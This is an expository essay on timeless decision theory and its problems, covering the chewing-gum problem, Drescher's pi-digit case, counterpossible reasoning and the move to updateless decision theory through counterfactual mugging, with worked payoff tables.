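Yudkowsky wants an agent that chews gum and takes only box B, and a principled reason for using the tickle defence in one case but not the other. Logical nodes suggest such a reason. An urge is a physical state through which the gene acts, so noticing the urge can screen off the gene. But while the result of Andy's reasoning is unknown, even a complete inspection of him doesn't screen off his choice from the one made in the Predictor's simulation of him. An evidential agent who is still deliberating could therefore chew gum and take only box B. If she became certain of her decision, though, the probabilities that EDT conditions on the other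 act would be undefined. A TDT agent avoids this problem because she sets her output instead of conditioning on it.

### A gene that selects a computation

The chewing-gum problem has no Predictor and no copied minds, so it isn't obvious why its graph would need a logical node. Yudkowsky justifies the node with an invented population in which the correlation persists. These people evolved to follow naive EDT, which is EDT without the tickle defence. About 50,000 years ago, early statisticians drew tables of death rates on cave walls, and people stopped chewing gum to convince themselves that they lacked the gene. Stopping harmed those who had it, until a mutation spread that gave carriers, and only carriers, a different way of making decisions.

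People without the gene now run a computation E, which outputs "avoid gum", and carriers run a computation X, which outputs "chew gum". Strictly speaking, a carrier named Mary asks whether Mary should chew, while a carrier named Norman asks whether Norman should. Yudkowsky treats these as one computation, because replacing each name with "I" makes the questions identical. His graph can be written as:

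- gene ← f₁(u₁)
- E ← f₂(u₂)
- X ← f₃(u₃)
- act ← the output of X if the gene is present, and of E if it is absent
- abscess ← f₄(gene, act, u₄)

Yudkowsky does not mention the arrow from chewing gum to the abscess, and at one point he says the two are independent once the gene is known. His mortality table contradicts this, since gum helps people both with and without the gene, and his conclusions depend on the arrow.

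The gene determines which computation a person runs, but it does not affect what either computation outputs. It is like a hidden switch that makes a calculator multiply 987 by either 678 or 679. Someone who sees the display can work out the position of the switch. But if she supposes that one of the products were a different number, she has no reason to suppose that the switch was in a different position.

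Likewise, an observer who sees a man named Louie chewing gum should conclude that he has the gene. Under TDT, however, an agent sets the output of a computation, and no arrow runs from E or X to the gene. If half the population has it, the possible settings give these results:

| Output of E | Output of X | People with the gene | People who die of an abscess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid gum | Avoid gum | 50% | 55% |
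| Avoid gum | Chew gum | 50% | 50% |
| Chew gum | Avoid gum | 50% | 53.5% |
| Chew gum | Chew gum | 50% | 48.5% |

Louie runs X, so he compares the top two rows and chews. If X had output "avoid gum", nobody would chew, and abstaining would no longer be a sign of good health. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, an arrow runs from the player's computation to the prediction, so setting a different output changes the contents of box B.

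### Other ways the gene could work

TDT's recommendation doesn't depend on the very strange assumption that the population is divided between two decision procedures. The gene might instead give people an urge to chew, while everyone reasons in the same way. An agent who notices the urge then knows that she has the gene, and compares 89% with 99%. If the urge is hidden from her, the output of her computation still doesn't influence her genes, so she compares 48.5% with 55%. The gene might also cause a compulsion that sometimes overrides her decision. Her decision would then matter only when the compulsion didn't act, but in those cases deciding to chew would lower her risk. She decides to chew in every version where no arrow leads from her computation to the gene.

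Yudkowsky's criticism of EDT applies only to versions of the story in which the carriers share a computation. He argues that a carrier who thinks "if only I avoided gum, I would probably not have the gene" is imagining an inconsistent world. Her own decision changes but the other carriers' decisions stay the same, so a single computation has two different outputs. He makes the same criticism of the causal agent in Newcomb's problem. If each carrier has an urge of a different strength and reasons separately, one can abstain while the rest chew without contradiction. EDT may still give bad advice in that case, but the explanation would have to be different.

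### Not knowing which computation one runs

In Yudkowsky's population, people who knew which computation they ran would know whether they had the gene. Even a naive evidential agent would then learn nothing about the gene from her own choice, so she would chew. The people who run E must therefore be unable to tell which computation they run.

Yudkowsky allows for an agent who is unsure which computation he runs by letting the gene node represent that uncertainty. Suppose Louie thinks he is equally likely to be running E or X. If he sets only X, with E left at "avoid gum", chewing lowers his risk from 55% to 50%. If he sets only E, with X left at "chew gum", chewing lowers his risk from 50% to 48.5%. He should chew either way, so he doesn't need to find out which computation he runs.

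This works because gum is good for everyone. Suppose instead that 14% of people without the gene died if they chewed and 11% if they didn't. Gum would then help people who run X and harm people who run E. Under TDT's formula, the agent sets the output of "this computation", but Louie doesn't know which node that is. He could set both nodes to the same output and weigh the results by the probability of the gene, *q*. Chewing would be better if 10*q* were greater than 3(1 − *q*), that is, if *q* exceeded about 23%. This is a natural extension of TDT, but the 2010 paper has no rule for such cases.

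### Genes and coins that fill boxes

Caspar Oesterheld's *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems* challenges the contrast with Newcomb's problem. In his variant, the Predictor looks only at the player's DNA. It leaves box B empty if she has a gene that most two-boxers have and most one-boxers lack, and otherwise puts in a million dollars. Taking both boxes corresponds to chewing gum, and an empty box B to the abscess. Oesterheld assumes most readers would take only box B, and asks why they would still chew gum.

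Wei Dai replied that the right choice depends on how the Predictor found the gene. If it picked a gene at random and this one merely happened to correlate with two-boxing, the player should take both boxes. But suppose it looked for the most common gene among two-boxers. If many people share the player's way of deciding, and a gene produces it, then their taking both boxes could make that gene the one the Predictor finds, so they would do better to take only box B. Dai was applying his own updateless theory, but a timeless agent could reason the same way by drawing an arrow from her computation to the result of the search. The chewing-gum problem is different because nobody searches for a gene that chewers share and then gives abscesses to the people who have it.

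The natural selection in Yudkowsky's story resembles such a search, since the mutation spread among carriers because X outputs "chew gum". The graph should arguably have an arrow from that output to the computation that carriers run, but this doesn't change TDT's recommendation. If X had output "avoid gum", the mutation would have had no advantage, and carriers would have gone on running E. They would still have had the gene, avoided gum and died 99% of the time.

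The forum post *Did EDT get it right all along?* (2017) replaces the gene with a coin. The Predictor tells the player that it tossed a coin before creating her. If it landed heads, the Predictor made her someone who would take only the opaque box, and put a million dollars inside. If it landed tails, the Predictor made her someone who would take both boxes, and left the opaque one empty. An evidential agent takes only the opaque box, while a timeless agent takes both because the coin doesn't depend on her computation, and gets $1,000. The post concludes that EDT gives the right answer.

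A commenter objected with a story about six children, three created after heads and three after tails. Three gurus each raise one child of each kind, and each guru teaches a different decision theory. Whatever the gurus teach, every heads child takes one box and becomes rich, and every tails child takes both. The post's author replied that the coin may also determine which arguments a child finds convincing. This is a fair point about the children's psychology, but it doesn't help EDT. Even a very good argument for one-boxing would not lead to more full boxes in this story, whereas in Newcomb's problem everyone it persuaded before the prediction would find a million dollars.

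In a second version, the Predictor creates the player in the same way, but then simulates her choice and fills the box according to the result. A timeless agent now takes only one box, although her choice and the contents of the box are correlated exactly as before. The post's author finds this puzzling. It follows from TDT's rule, because the contents now depend on the output of her computation, while in the first version they depended only on the coin.

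## Which arrows connect different computations

To compare its options under timeless decision theory (TDT), an agent has to know which other computations' outputs would change if its own did. Exact copies are easy because they share its node. But other computations are only similar to the agent's, and some are unrelated to it.

### Chains of mechanisms and chains of proof

Yudkowsky's 2010 paper gives no general rule for which arrows connect different computations, and he doubted that causal graphs could supply one. Causal graphs suit chains of mechanisms, where each step has unmodelled influences. For example, rain makes the sidewalk wet and the wetness makes it slippery, but other things affect each step, so someone who knows that it rained can still learn something by looking at the sidewalk. The steps of a proof have no unmodelled influences. If A implies B and B implies C, then knowing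 A is enough to prove B, C and everything else that follows from A.

Proofs also lack a causal direction. An earthquake can set off a burglar alarm but not vice versa, even though each is evidence of the other. In logic, "if not A, then B" and "if not B, then A" are both equivalent to "A or B", so neither form shows which way an arrow should point.

In the paper, Yudkowsky let two computations share a node if they provably had the same output, as Andy and the simplified model of him did. He admitted that any other connection between computations, such as the arrow to a fallible prediction, was ad hoc.

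### Why provable equivalence is not enough

Even the shared node needs a restriction. Suppose an agent can output 0 or 1 and will in fact output 1. "The agent outputs 1" and "678 × 987 = 669186" are then both true. Logicians count two statements as equivalent if they are both true or both false, so these two are equivalent. Anyone can prove this by running the agent's program and doing the multiplication. If every provable equivalence justified a shared node, the agent's output and the product would share one. Setting the output to 0 would then change the product, and with it the displays in Mongolia and on Neptune.

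This would also spoil the agent's decisions. Suppose it holds a ticket that pays $100 if the Mongolian calculator shows 669168, the wrong answer. If the agent in fact outputs 1, the shared node implies that outputting 0 would have made the ticket pay. If it outputs 0, the same kind of proof links 0 to the right answer, which implies that outputting 1 would have made the ticket pay. Either way, the agent seems to have missed out on $100, although nothing it could do would affect the calculator.

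A natural repair is to ignore proofs that work by finding both outputs. Someone who compares two programs line by line may see that they must agree without learning what either returns. Yudkowsky pointed out that mathematicians already make a similar distinction. They took seriously the fact that the Taniyama conjecture implied Fermat's last theorem, even before they knew whether the conjecture was true. Nobody takes "2 = 1 implies Fermat's last theorem" seriously, though it is just as valid.

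But the repair makes the arrows depend on what a reasoner knows so far, and Gary Drescher found a case where that knowledge produces the wrong arrow.

### Drescher's problem

Drescher asked Yudkowsky what it means for one computation to depend on another. Yudkowsky answered that computation D depends on computation C if supposing different outputs for C lets us infer something new about D's output, given our current, incomplete knowledge of logic. In the simplest case, each supposed output of C determines D's output exactly. Drescher (2010), in *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*, argued that this definition leads a timeless agent to try to control the digits of π.

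His example uses a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The small box holds $1,000. Before deciding whether to fill the large one, the Predictor runs two computations:

- D is a perfect simulation of the agent, and finds out whether she would take only the large box if she saw a million dollars in it.
- E finds out whether a certain digit of π is zero. The Predictor picks a digit so far along that the agent can only give this a probability of 10%.

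The Predictor fills the large box if exactly one of the two answers is yes. The agent knows all this and sees the million.

Let C be her decision computation. If she supposes that C outputs "only the large box", D's answer is yes, so E's must be no. If C instead outputs "both boxes", D's answer is no, so E's must be yes. Each output of C determines E's output, so E depends on C by Yudkowsky's definition. When she sets C, she must therefore change E to match.

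Suppose the agent also values the digit of π being zero at a billion dollars. She calculates that taking only the large box is worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,001,001,000, so she takes both in order to make the digit zero.

To show that this is a mistake, Drescher imagined many players who each face a different digit. About 10% of the digits are zero in each group, whether the players would take only the large box or both boxes. But the first group finds the million 90% of the time and the second only 10%. Wei Dai supplied the figure of a billion dollars and worked out the payoffs, assuming that a player who finds the large box empty takes both.

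| What the player does on seeing the million | Digit is zero (10%) | Digit is not zero (90%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes only the large box | $1,000,001,000 | $1,000,000 | $100,900,100 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,001,001,000 | $1,000 | $100,101,000 |

The billion adds the same $100 million to both averages. What remains favours taking one box by $799,100.

One unconvinced reader pointed out that everyone who sees the million and takes both boxes does turn out to have a zero digit, and asked why the agent shouldn't do the same. Drescher replied that if the agent took both boxes, the large box would probably have been empty, even though she can see that it is full. TDT should give this answer, but the answer assumes that D would change and the digit would not. Yudkowsky's definition was supposed to establish that assumption, but it implies the opposite.

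### Two repairs

Yudkowsky agreed that this part of the theory was unfinished and suggested two ways to complete it. One was to construct a graph of mathematics itself, recording which facts make other facts true. D and E would both have arrows to the fact that exactly one of them holds, so changing D would change that fact but not E. He had considered a similar ordering for Drescher's example of action A6, with the comparison of the actions' values as a parent of the agent's output. He conceded that the idea was intuitive but not settled, because D is as fixed as E, and changing either makes the model inconsistent.

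He preferred his other suggestion, which was to separate mathematical knowledge gained by reasoning from mathematical knowledge gained by observation. The agent learned that exactly one of D and E holds by looking into a box. That is a physical fact with arrows from both computations, so it belongs in the causal graph:

- C → D
- D → large box
- E → large box

No arrow leads from C to E, and the agent can apply Pearl's three steps as the hitchhiker did. Suppose she initially gave herself a 50% chance of taking only the large box. After she sees the million, the probability of a zero digit is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.45), or 10%. If she sets C to "only the large box", the box has a 90% chance of being full, so the choice is worth $900,000. Setting C to "both boxes" is worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000. The billion-dollar wish adds the same amount to both values, so she takes only the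 large box.

Yudkowsky tried to state a general principle behind this. For D to control something else, our uncertainty about the two must be linked in a way that doesn't depend on anyone having already computed D. Once somebody has computed D, the result is an ordinary physical fact that can be correlated with anything. A messenger who had run the simulation and looked out of the window could truthfully tell the agent, "Either you will take one box or it is raining, but not both." The agent could then infer the weather from her choice, but she should not conclude that her choice controls it.

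The principle also explains a puzzle about the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Suppose the Predictor tells a player that she will make the same choice as Agent X. This alone doesn't show that she should cooperate, because Agent X may be a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it. The Predictor may have simulated the player, seen her defect, and noticed that the two matched. If she had cooperated, the paper would still have read "Defect". Several readers thought she should cooperate anyway, since the only outcomes consistent with the Predictor's statement are that both cooperate or both defect. Another reader replied that if the Predictor told someone her answer would match a certain digit of π, this would not let her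 choose the digit.

### What the links mean

Drescher found neither repair clear enough to test. He asked whether the links in a graph of mathematics would stand for logical inference or for something else, what would stop them from forming cycles, and whether mathematical causation made any sense. Cycles are a real danger because equivalent theorems can each be proved from the other, but in a causal graph one of them has to come first. He also asked why anyone with a device for finding such links would bother with the rest of TDT, since they could use the device to check directly whether taking one box would lead to a million dollars.

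He also doubted the distinction between reasoning and observation. Suppose the agent gives a conjecture to a theorem-proving program, and the screen shows that it is true. She has observed a physical object, but surely she has also learned a mathematical fact that she may use. Now suppose the Predictor calculates from the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe that the large box will be full, and tells the agent this while her eyes are shut. She then knows what she would have learned by looking, but knows it as a mathematical result.

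Yudkowsky's principle partly answers this, because it concerns whether anyone has already computed D, not whether the agent learned something by observation. A theorem prover working on an unrelated conjecture hasn't computed D, so the agent may use its result freely. A simulation of the whole universe has computed D in the process, so she must treat what it reveals as she would treat seeing the million.

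The rule is still circular, because to apply it the agent has to recognise which facts somebody obtained by way of D. Drescher noted that the arrows could not define dependence, because one needs to understand dependence before drawing them. In his last attempt in the discussion, Yudkowsky proposed two layers. In the upper layer, logical links that allow inference in either direction would connect abstract computations such as C and D. The lower layer would be a causal graph of physical events, with arrows in one direction only. Anything the agent learned from a physical effect of her own decision would stay in the lower layer. Yudkowsky could only hope that this rule was a special case of something more elegant.

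Dai's theory avoids Drescher's trap because the agent evaluates her policy as if she hadn't yet seen the million, and at that point her choice and the digit are independent. Dai wrote each problem as a short program for the world, using one symbol for the agent's choice wherever it occurred. In the transparent-box problem, both the simulation and the real agent get that symbol. But a causal decision theorist could write a program that used the symbol for the real agent and a constant for the simulation, under which taking both boxes is the better choice. Drescher asked Dai what justifies using the same symbol for both, and the same question applies to TDT's shared nodes.

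### A node for every algorithm

In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein looked for a definition that would do this without human judgement. TDT's logical counterfactuals are counterpossibles, which are counterfactuals whose "if" part is logically impossible.

They consider a prisoner's dilemma between two identical programs, with these payoffs for the first player:

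| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

A causal agent who thinks the other player will cooperate with probability *p* expects 2*p* from cooperating and 2*p* + 1 from defecting, so she defects. In their first attempt, each algorithm has its own node, with arrows to the acts it determines. The agent sets her algorithm's node to each option in turn, calculates a payoff of 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, and cooperates. They present this as a version of updateless decision theory, but Yudkowsky described the same procedure for TDT.

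The agent first needs the graph. For causal decision theory (CDT), someone has to decide which physical events make up the agent's act. For timeless decision theory, they must also separate algorithms from the machines that run them and recognise when two machines run the same algorithm, even if the other player's program is in a different programming language or its author deliberately scrambled it.

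Detecting exact copies would still not be enough. Suppose the other player does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. With an arrow from the agent's algorithm to the other player's act, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so the agent should cooperate. The same is true whenever the other player matches her more than 75% of the time. A search for exact copies would find none here, so the graph would lack the arrow and she would defect.

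The graph also needs a rule for how a change to one algorithm affects another. In the 80% case the rule is clear, because the other player's program refers to the agent's. But an opponent might base its choice on an imperfect model of the agent, or run a program that merely tends to agree with hers. Soares and Fallenstein had no account of how changing one logical fact affects another in such cases. Their first attempt therefore fails at the same point as Yudkowsky's arrow to the fallible Predictor.

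### Searching for proofs

The second attempt does not use a graph. If the environment is a program that contains the agent, then the consequences of an output are mathematical facts, and the agent can look for them by searching for proofs. It lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. Starting with the best, it checks for each action whether Peano arithmetic proves the statement "if I take this action, this outcome results". It takes the first action for which a proof exists.

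In the prisoner's dilemma between copies, the agent first looks for a way to get a payoff of 3. Neither cooperating nor defecting leads to 3, because the other player will do the same as the agent. The agent then looks for a way to get 2, finds a proof that cooperating leads to it, and cooperates. It doesn't need to be told where its copies are, because any proof about the environment takes them into account, however they are disguised. Supposing a different output also doesn't change the results of multiplication, because the axioms prove that 678 × 987 is 669186 without mentioning the agent.

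No computer could carry out this search in full, because no program can always tell whether a proof exists. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they wanted to define the best choice, not to build a practical agent. They are more concerned about settings where no proof exists. In an environment with chance events, an action may make a good outcome likely without guaranteeing it. The axioms may also be too weak when other agents are searching for proofs about what this one will do.

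The method can fail even in a very simple environment. Suppose the actions High, Med and Low lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1, and we use the search to find the best action for a program that always outputs Low. The axioms prove that this program does not output Med. In standard logic, an "if" statement with a false antecedent is true (logicians call this the principle of explosion), so the axioms also prove "if the program outputs Med, the outcome is worth 3". If the search considers Med before High, it recommends Med, which is actually worth 2.

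The trouble disappears when the program under evaluation is the search itself. Soares and Fallenstein credit the argument to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, and it runs as follows:

1. Suppose the axioms prove that the agent does not take some action.
2. By explosion, they also prove that this action leads to the best outcome on the list.
3. The search begins with the best outcome, so it must stop there. It returns either this action or another one that provably leads to the best outcome.
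4. It can't return this action, or the axioms would be inconsistent.
5. It therefore returns the other one, and because the agent really takes that action, she really gets the best outcome.

If an agent's axioms don't rule out any of her actions, she can't prove arbitrary consequences by explosion, and the proofs she finds describe real consequences. This makes precise Yudkowsky's claim that a deliberating agent can't see that her other options are impossible. But it only works for an agent reasoning about herself. Someone advising another program, or explaining why its choice was a mistake, may already be able to prove what the program does, and the method then lets them prove anything about the actions it doesn't take.

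An extension to uncertain environments would require probabilities conditional on each action the agent could take. If the agent won't take an action, that condition has probability zero, and the usual formula divides by zero. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic would fail if an algorithm's output were different from its actual output, and how that failure would affect other algorithms. They are not sure the question has an answer.

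### Mechanised causal graphs

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (Matt MacDermott, Tom Everitt and Francesco Belardinelli, 2023) uses mechanised graphs, in which each ordinary variable has a second node for its mechanism, the rule that determines its value from its causes. The mechanism for an act is the agent's decision rule. Decision theories then differ in whether the agent treats her choice as an observation or an intervention, and in whether that observation or intervention is on the act or on the decision rule.

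In Newcomb's problem, for example, an agent who intervenes on her act takes both boxes, but one who intervenes on her decision rule takes only box B, like the agent described earlier who sets her inner makeup. Intervening on the rule supposes nothing impossible, because a player could have had a different rule.

The graph makes the disagreement easier to state, but the modeller still has to draw the arrows between mechanisms. In the case of the two engineers who independently wrote the same program, an agent who intervenes on her rule will still take both boxes if the graph contains only physical connections. To reach TDT's recommendation, the modeller has to connect the rules on the grounds that they are the same computation.

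### Impossible antecedents

Some philosophers would say there is no fact about where these arrows go. On David Lewis's account of counterfactuals, "if A were so, B would be so" is true when B holds in the possible worlds where A holds that are most like ours. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, and the statement is trivially true whatever B is. For an agent that will take both boxes, "if my computation output 'one box', I would get a million dollars" and "if my computation output 'one box', I would get nothing" are then both true, so the agent can't use such statements to rank its options.

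The usual reply is that people distinguish good counterpossibles from bad ones. Soares and Fallenstein give an example from computer science. Most experts believe that P is not equal to NP, which roughly means that some problems are hard to solve even though a proposed solution is easy to check. Much of the internet's security depends on such problems. It seems right that this security would fail if P equalled NP, and it would still seem right after someone proved that they differ. The philosopher Daniel Nolan used the example of Thomas Hobbes, who tried to square the circle, a construction now known to be impossible. If Hobbes had secretly succeeded, sick children in South America would not have cared, and the claim that they would have looks plainly false.

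Nolan concluded that we should add impossible worlds to the possible ones, and judge a counterpossible by the impossible worlds most like ours. This allows some counterpossibles to be false, but it doesn't tell a timeless agent where to draw arrows unless we can say which impossible worlds are most like ours. In Drescher's problem, the agent must decide whether the closer impossible world is one where her output and the contents of the box have changed or one where her output and a digit of π have changed. Mercier and colleagues propose assigning probabilities to impossible worlds, but this doesn't settle which of the two is closer.

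Timothy Williamson, who defends the view that counterpossibles are trivially true, argues that if 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and by repeated subtraction 0 would be 1, so a pupil who got no answers right would have got one right. Each step looks as reasonable as the one before, so it is hard to say where the reasoning should have stopped. The calculators raise the same problem. Anyone who supposes that 678 × 987 is 669168, and remembers that 8 × 7 is 56, reaches a contradiction in one line. They must either give up 8 × 7 = 56 as well or refuse to use it.

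A defender of TDT can answer that ordinary counterfactuals can also be evaluated in more than one way. W. V. Quine asked what would be so if Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots. Both might have been French or both Italian, and nothing seems to settle which. We still use counterfactuals because in most practical cases the doubtful ones don't affect what we should do.

This answer works for TDT when every reasonable way of filling in the impossible world ranks the options in the same order. That is true for two exact copies in a prisoner's dilemma, if we grant that a computation has the same output everywhere. In Drescher's problem, the order depends on whether the agent holds the digit fixed. Against an opponent who thinks only somewhat like her, it depends on how much a change in her output would change his.

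## Why updateless and functional decision theory replaced it

An agent following timeless decision theory (TDT) can draw every arrow in her causal graph correctly and still make a choice that Yudkowsky considered wrong. He knew this before he published the theory. The problem comes from how the agent uses what she has already observed.

### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes the standard case. The Predictor, which never lies, tells an agent that it tossed a fair coin and the coin landed tails, then asks her for $100. If the coin had landed heads, the Predictor would have given her $10,000, but only if it had predicted that she would pay on tails. Her answer has no other consequences.

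Before the toss, a plan to pay on tails is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a plan to refuse is worth $0. After the coin lands tails, she knows that she can't get the $10,000 and that paying will leave her $100 poorer.

Nesov ruled out the easy reasons for paying. The agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed, so she can't bind herself in advance, for example by signing a contract to forfeit $1,000 if she refuses. She will never meet the Predictor again, so paying won't help her reputation. The coin is also deterministic, so on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics it lands the same way in practically every branch of reality. A quantum coin would land heads in some branches, and her payment would make someone there richer.

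In July 2009 Yudkowsky discussed a version with higher stakes, in which the agent gives up $1,000 for the sake of a possible $1,000,000. He thought the agent should obviously pay, because an agent who expected many such offers would rewrite herself to accept them. But he admitted, "I don't have a general theory which replies 'Yes'". In the same post he counted Parfit's hitchhiker among the problems TDT had solved. The hitchhiker also pays for something already settled, so it isn't obvious why TDT should handle one case and not the other.

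### The rescue and the coin

The two graphs show the difference. Let D be the output of the agent's computation when someone asks her for the money. The hitchhiker's graph is:

- D ← f₁(u₁)
- driver's prediction ← f₂(D, u₂)
- rescue ← f₃(driver's prediction)
- result ← f₄(rescue, D)

The graph for counterfactual mugging is:

- D ← g₁(v₁)
- coin ← g₂(v₂)
- Predictor's prediction ← g₃(D)
- result ← g₄(coin, Predictor's prediction, D)

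In both cases the agent follows Pearl's three steps. If the hitchhiker sets D to "refuse", the driver predicts the refusal and does not rescue her, so she chooses to pay.

The agent facing the Predictor sees tails and infers that v₂, the hidden influences on the coin, produced tails. No arrow leads from D to the coin, so the coin lands tails whatever output she sets. The prediction changes with D, but it brings her money only after heads. Paying is therefore worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0, so she refuses.

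The table compares this method with two others, for a driver who makes no mistakes and a traveller who values her life at $1,000,000.

| Use of the observation | Hitchhiker pays | Hitchhiker refuses | Agent pays the Predictor | Agent refuses the Predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infers the background, then recomputes (TDT) | $999,900 | $0 | −$100 | $0 |
| Holds the observation fixed | $999,900 | $1,000,000 | −$100 | $0 |
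| Leaves it out of the calculation | $999,900 | $0 | $4,950 | $0 |

The second row shows that the logical node alone isn't enough to get the hitchhiker rescued. If she intervened on D but held the rescue fixed, she would keep her $100, and a driver who foresaw this would leave her behind. The third row is the only one in which both agents pay.

Yudkowsky explained the failure in much the same way. In the comments on *Towards a New Decision Theory*, he wrote that once the agent has seen the coin, she no longer gives heads a probability of one half, and that TDT did not cover the case. The LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* says instead that TDT's answer "seems undefined", which would be right if the theory left open whether the agent should take the coin into account. But Yudkowsky's formula gives the probability of each outcome "given the rest of the universe", which includes the coin,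 so an agent who left it out would be following a different theory.

She might pay under TDT if the Predictor worked by simulating her. Suppose it runs a simulation only after heads and tells the simulated agent that the coin landed tails. An agent who hears the request is then equally likely to be the simulation or the real person. If she wants the real person to be rich, paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, which is $4,950 again. Like the simulated Andy in Newcomb's problem, she has a purely causal reason to do what the Predictor rewards. The theories disagree about counterfactual mugging only when the Predictor predicts her choice without creating anyone who faces the request, perhaps by proving something about her program.

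### Should anyone pay?

A reader of Nesov's post defended paying by imagining that the coin had landed heads. In that case, the Predictor says it would have handed over $10,000 if it hadn't predicted a refusal. Anyone who heard this would wish they were the sort of person who pays, and being that sort of person means paying when the coin lands tails.

A second reader objected that the two results are no longer equally likely, because the coin has already landed. This objection is stronger than it looks, because the reader can agree that it would have been good to be the sort of person who pays, yet deny that this is a reason to pay now. Two-boxers draw the same distinction in Newcomb's problem. A defender of TDT rejects it there, but TDT gives him a reason to treat the two cases differently. In Newcomb's problem, the million dollars depends on the agent's output even given everything the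 agent knows. Once the coin has landed tails, no money that the agent could still receive depends on that output.

Some critics of paying appeal to a principle of guaranteed payoffs, on which an agent who is certain what each option would give her should take the best one. The principle is plausible, but it prevents her from making some profitable bets. Suppose a good predictor offers her $200 if a coin lands heads in return for $100 if it lands tails. Nobody can force the loser to pay, and the predictor will pay her only if it predicts that she would have paid had she lost. She gains $50 on average if she is willing to pay when she loses. But if she follows the principle, she will refuse to pay, so the predictor won't pay her when she wins.

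In a symmetrical version of Nesov's case, always paying benefits the agent whichever way the coin lands. The Predictor asks for $100 after either result, and then gives her $10,000 if she would have paid after the other one. She leaves with $9,900 if she always pays and with nothing if she always refuses. If a timeless agent's graph has one logical node for her answers after heads and after tails, because the two situations differ only in a label, then setting it to "pay" brings her the $10,000. If the graph has separate nodes, she sees only the loss of $100 and refuses. An agent who chose a plan for both results before the toss would pay without having to decide whether the two computations were the same.

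Another reader of Nesov's post asked about a second being, which gives $10,000 to people who would refuse to pay the Predictor. Suppose an agent has a probability *p* of meeting the second being and otherwise meets the Predictor. With Nesov's figures, a plan to pay is worth (1 − *p*) × $4,950 and a plan to refuse is worth *p* × $10,000, so paying is better only if *p* is below about 33%. Most people have no reason to think the second being is nearly that likely. But the example shows that the case for paying depends on the probabilities the agent started with, including the probabilities of offers it will never receive.

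### Dai's updateless agent

In August 2009, less than a month after Yudkowsky listed his unsolved problems, Wei Dai proposed an agent that pays in counterfactual mugging. *Towards a New Decision Theory* describes the agent as a program with a fixed list of world programs, each representing a way the world might be and having a fixed weight. When the agent receives an input, it estimates how every world program would run if the agent responded to that input with each possible output, then chooses the output with the best weighted result. The input determines which response the agent is choosing but never changes the weights.

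Dai wrote counterfactual mugging as a short program in which the agent starts with $100. If it pays, it ends up with $0 after tails and $10,100 after heads, an average of $5,050. If it refuses, it has $100 either way. The tails world keeps its weight of one half even when the agent's input is "tails", so the agent pays. (Dai's program swaps heads and tails.) His proposal later became known as updateless decision theory (UDT).

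An agent that never updates its probabilities can still respond to evidence, as Dai showed with an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states the probability that the ball will be red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual colour. Its best responses are 1/2 for the first ball, 4/9 after one red ball, and 3/8 after two, which are the same probabilities that ordinary updating gives.

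To see why, suppose the agent responds to one red ball with the probability *q*. This response affects its score only in the half of cases where the first ball was red. In those cases, the second ball is red 4/9 of the time. The response therefore adds the following to its average score:

½ × [4/9 × log q + 5/9 × log(1 − q)]

This is largest when *q* is 4/9, with or without the factor of ½. Cases where the first ball was white can be ignored because the response to a red ball has no effect in them. Counterfactual mugging is different because the agent's response to tails also determines what it receives after heads.

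In Dai's post, the agent chooses an output only for the input it has received. This can fail when copies receive different inputs and have to coordinate. Suppose two copies are in separate rooms, and one sees the number 1 while the other sees 2. Each says "left" or "right", and they win a prize only if their answers differ. The copy that sees 1 has no reason to prefer either word unless it knows how the other will respond to 2. An agent that chooses a complete mapping from inputs to outputs can pick "left for 1, right for 2" and win. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's summary later that month, Dai described his theory as choosing between such mappings. He had already considered a programmer with unlimited time who writes a table of the best response to every possible input for the agent to follow.

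Dai credited Nesov with solving the problem without updating. Another participant said he and a colleague had noticed the same rule months earlier. They had left it unpolished, partly because it didn't specify how an agent should reason about unknown mathematical facts or about programs that refer to each other.

### Evidential or causal

Dai also noticed that his theory and Yudkowsky's handle hypothetical outputs differently. Yudkowsky's agent deletes the arrows into a node and sets the node's value. Dai's agent temporarily assumes, as an axiom, that its program is equivalent to a certain mapping, then recomputes all its probabilities. Dai called his version evidential and Yudkowsky's causal, and asked what advantage the causal version had.

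Yudkowsky replied that the difference might disappear if the agent didn't update, though he wasn't yet sure this worked. An example in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) supports his guess. An artificial agent that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the agent finds out whether there is a scandal. He sends the agent a message demanding $100 million in either of two cases: there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. The message explains all this.

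Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent pays when the message arrives. Given the message, paying means that there is no scandal, so it loses $100 million instead of $150 million. But the payment has no effect on the scandal. Soares and Fallenstein use the case against EDT, but the result changes if the agent evaluates its plan before any message arrives:

- A plan to pay costs 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million on average.
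- A plan to refuse costs 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million on average.

An evidential agent that chose its plan in advance would therefore refuse, as a causal agent would. The mistake came from reasoning evidentially after updating on the message.

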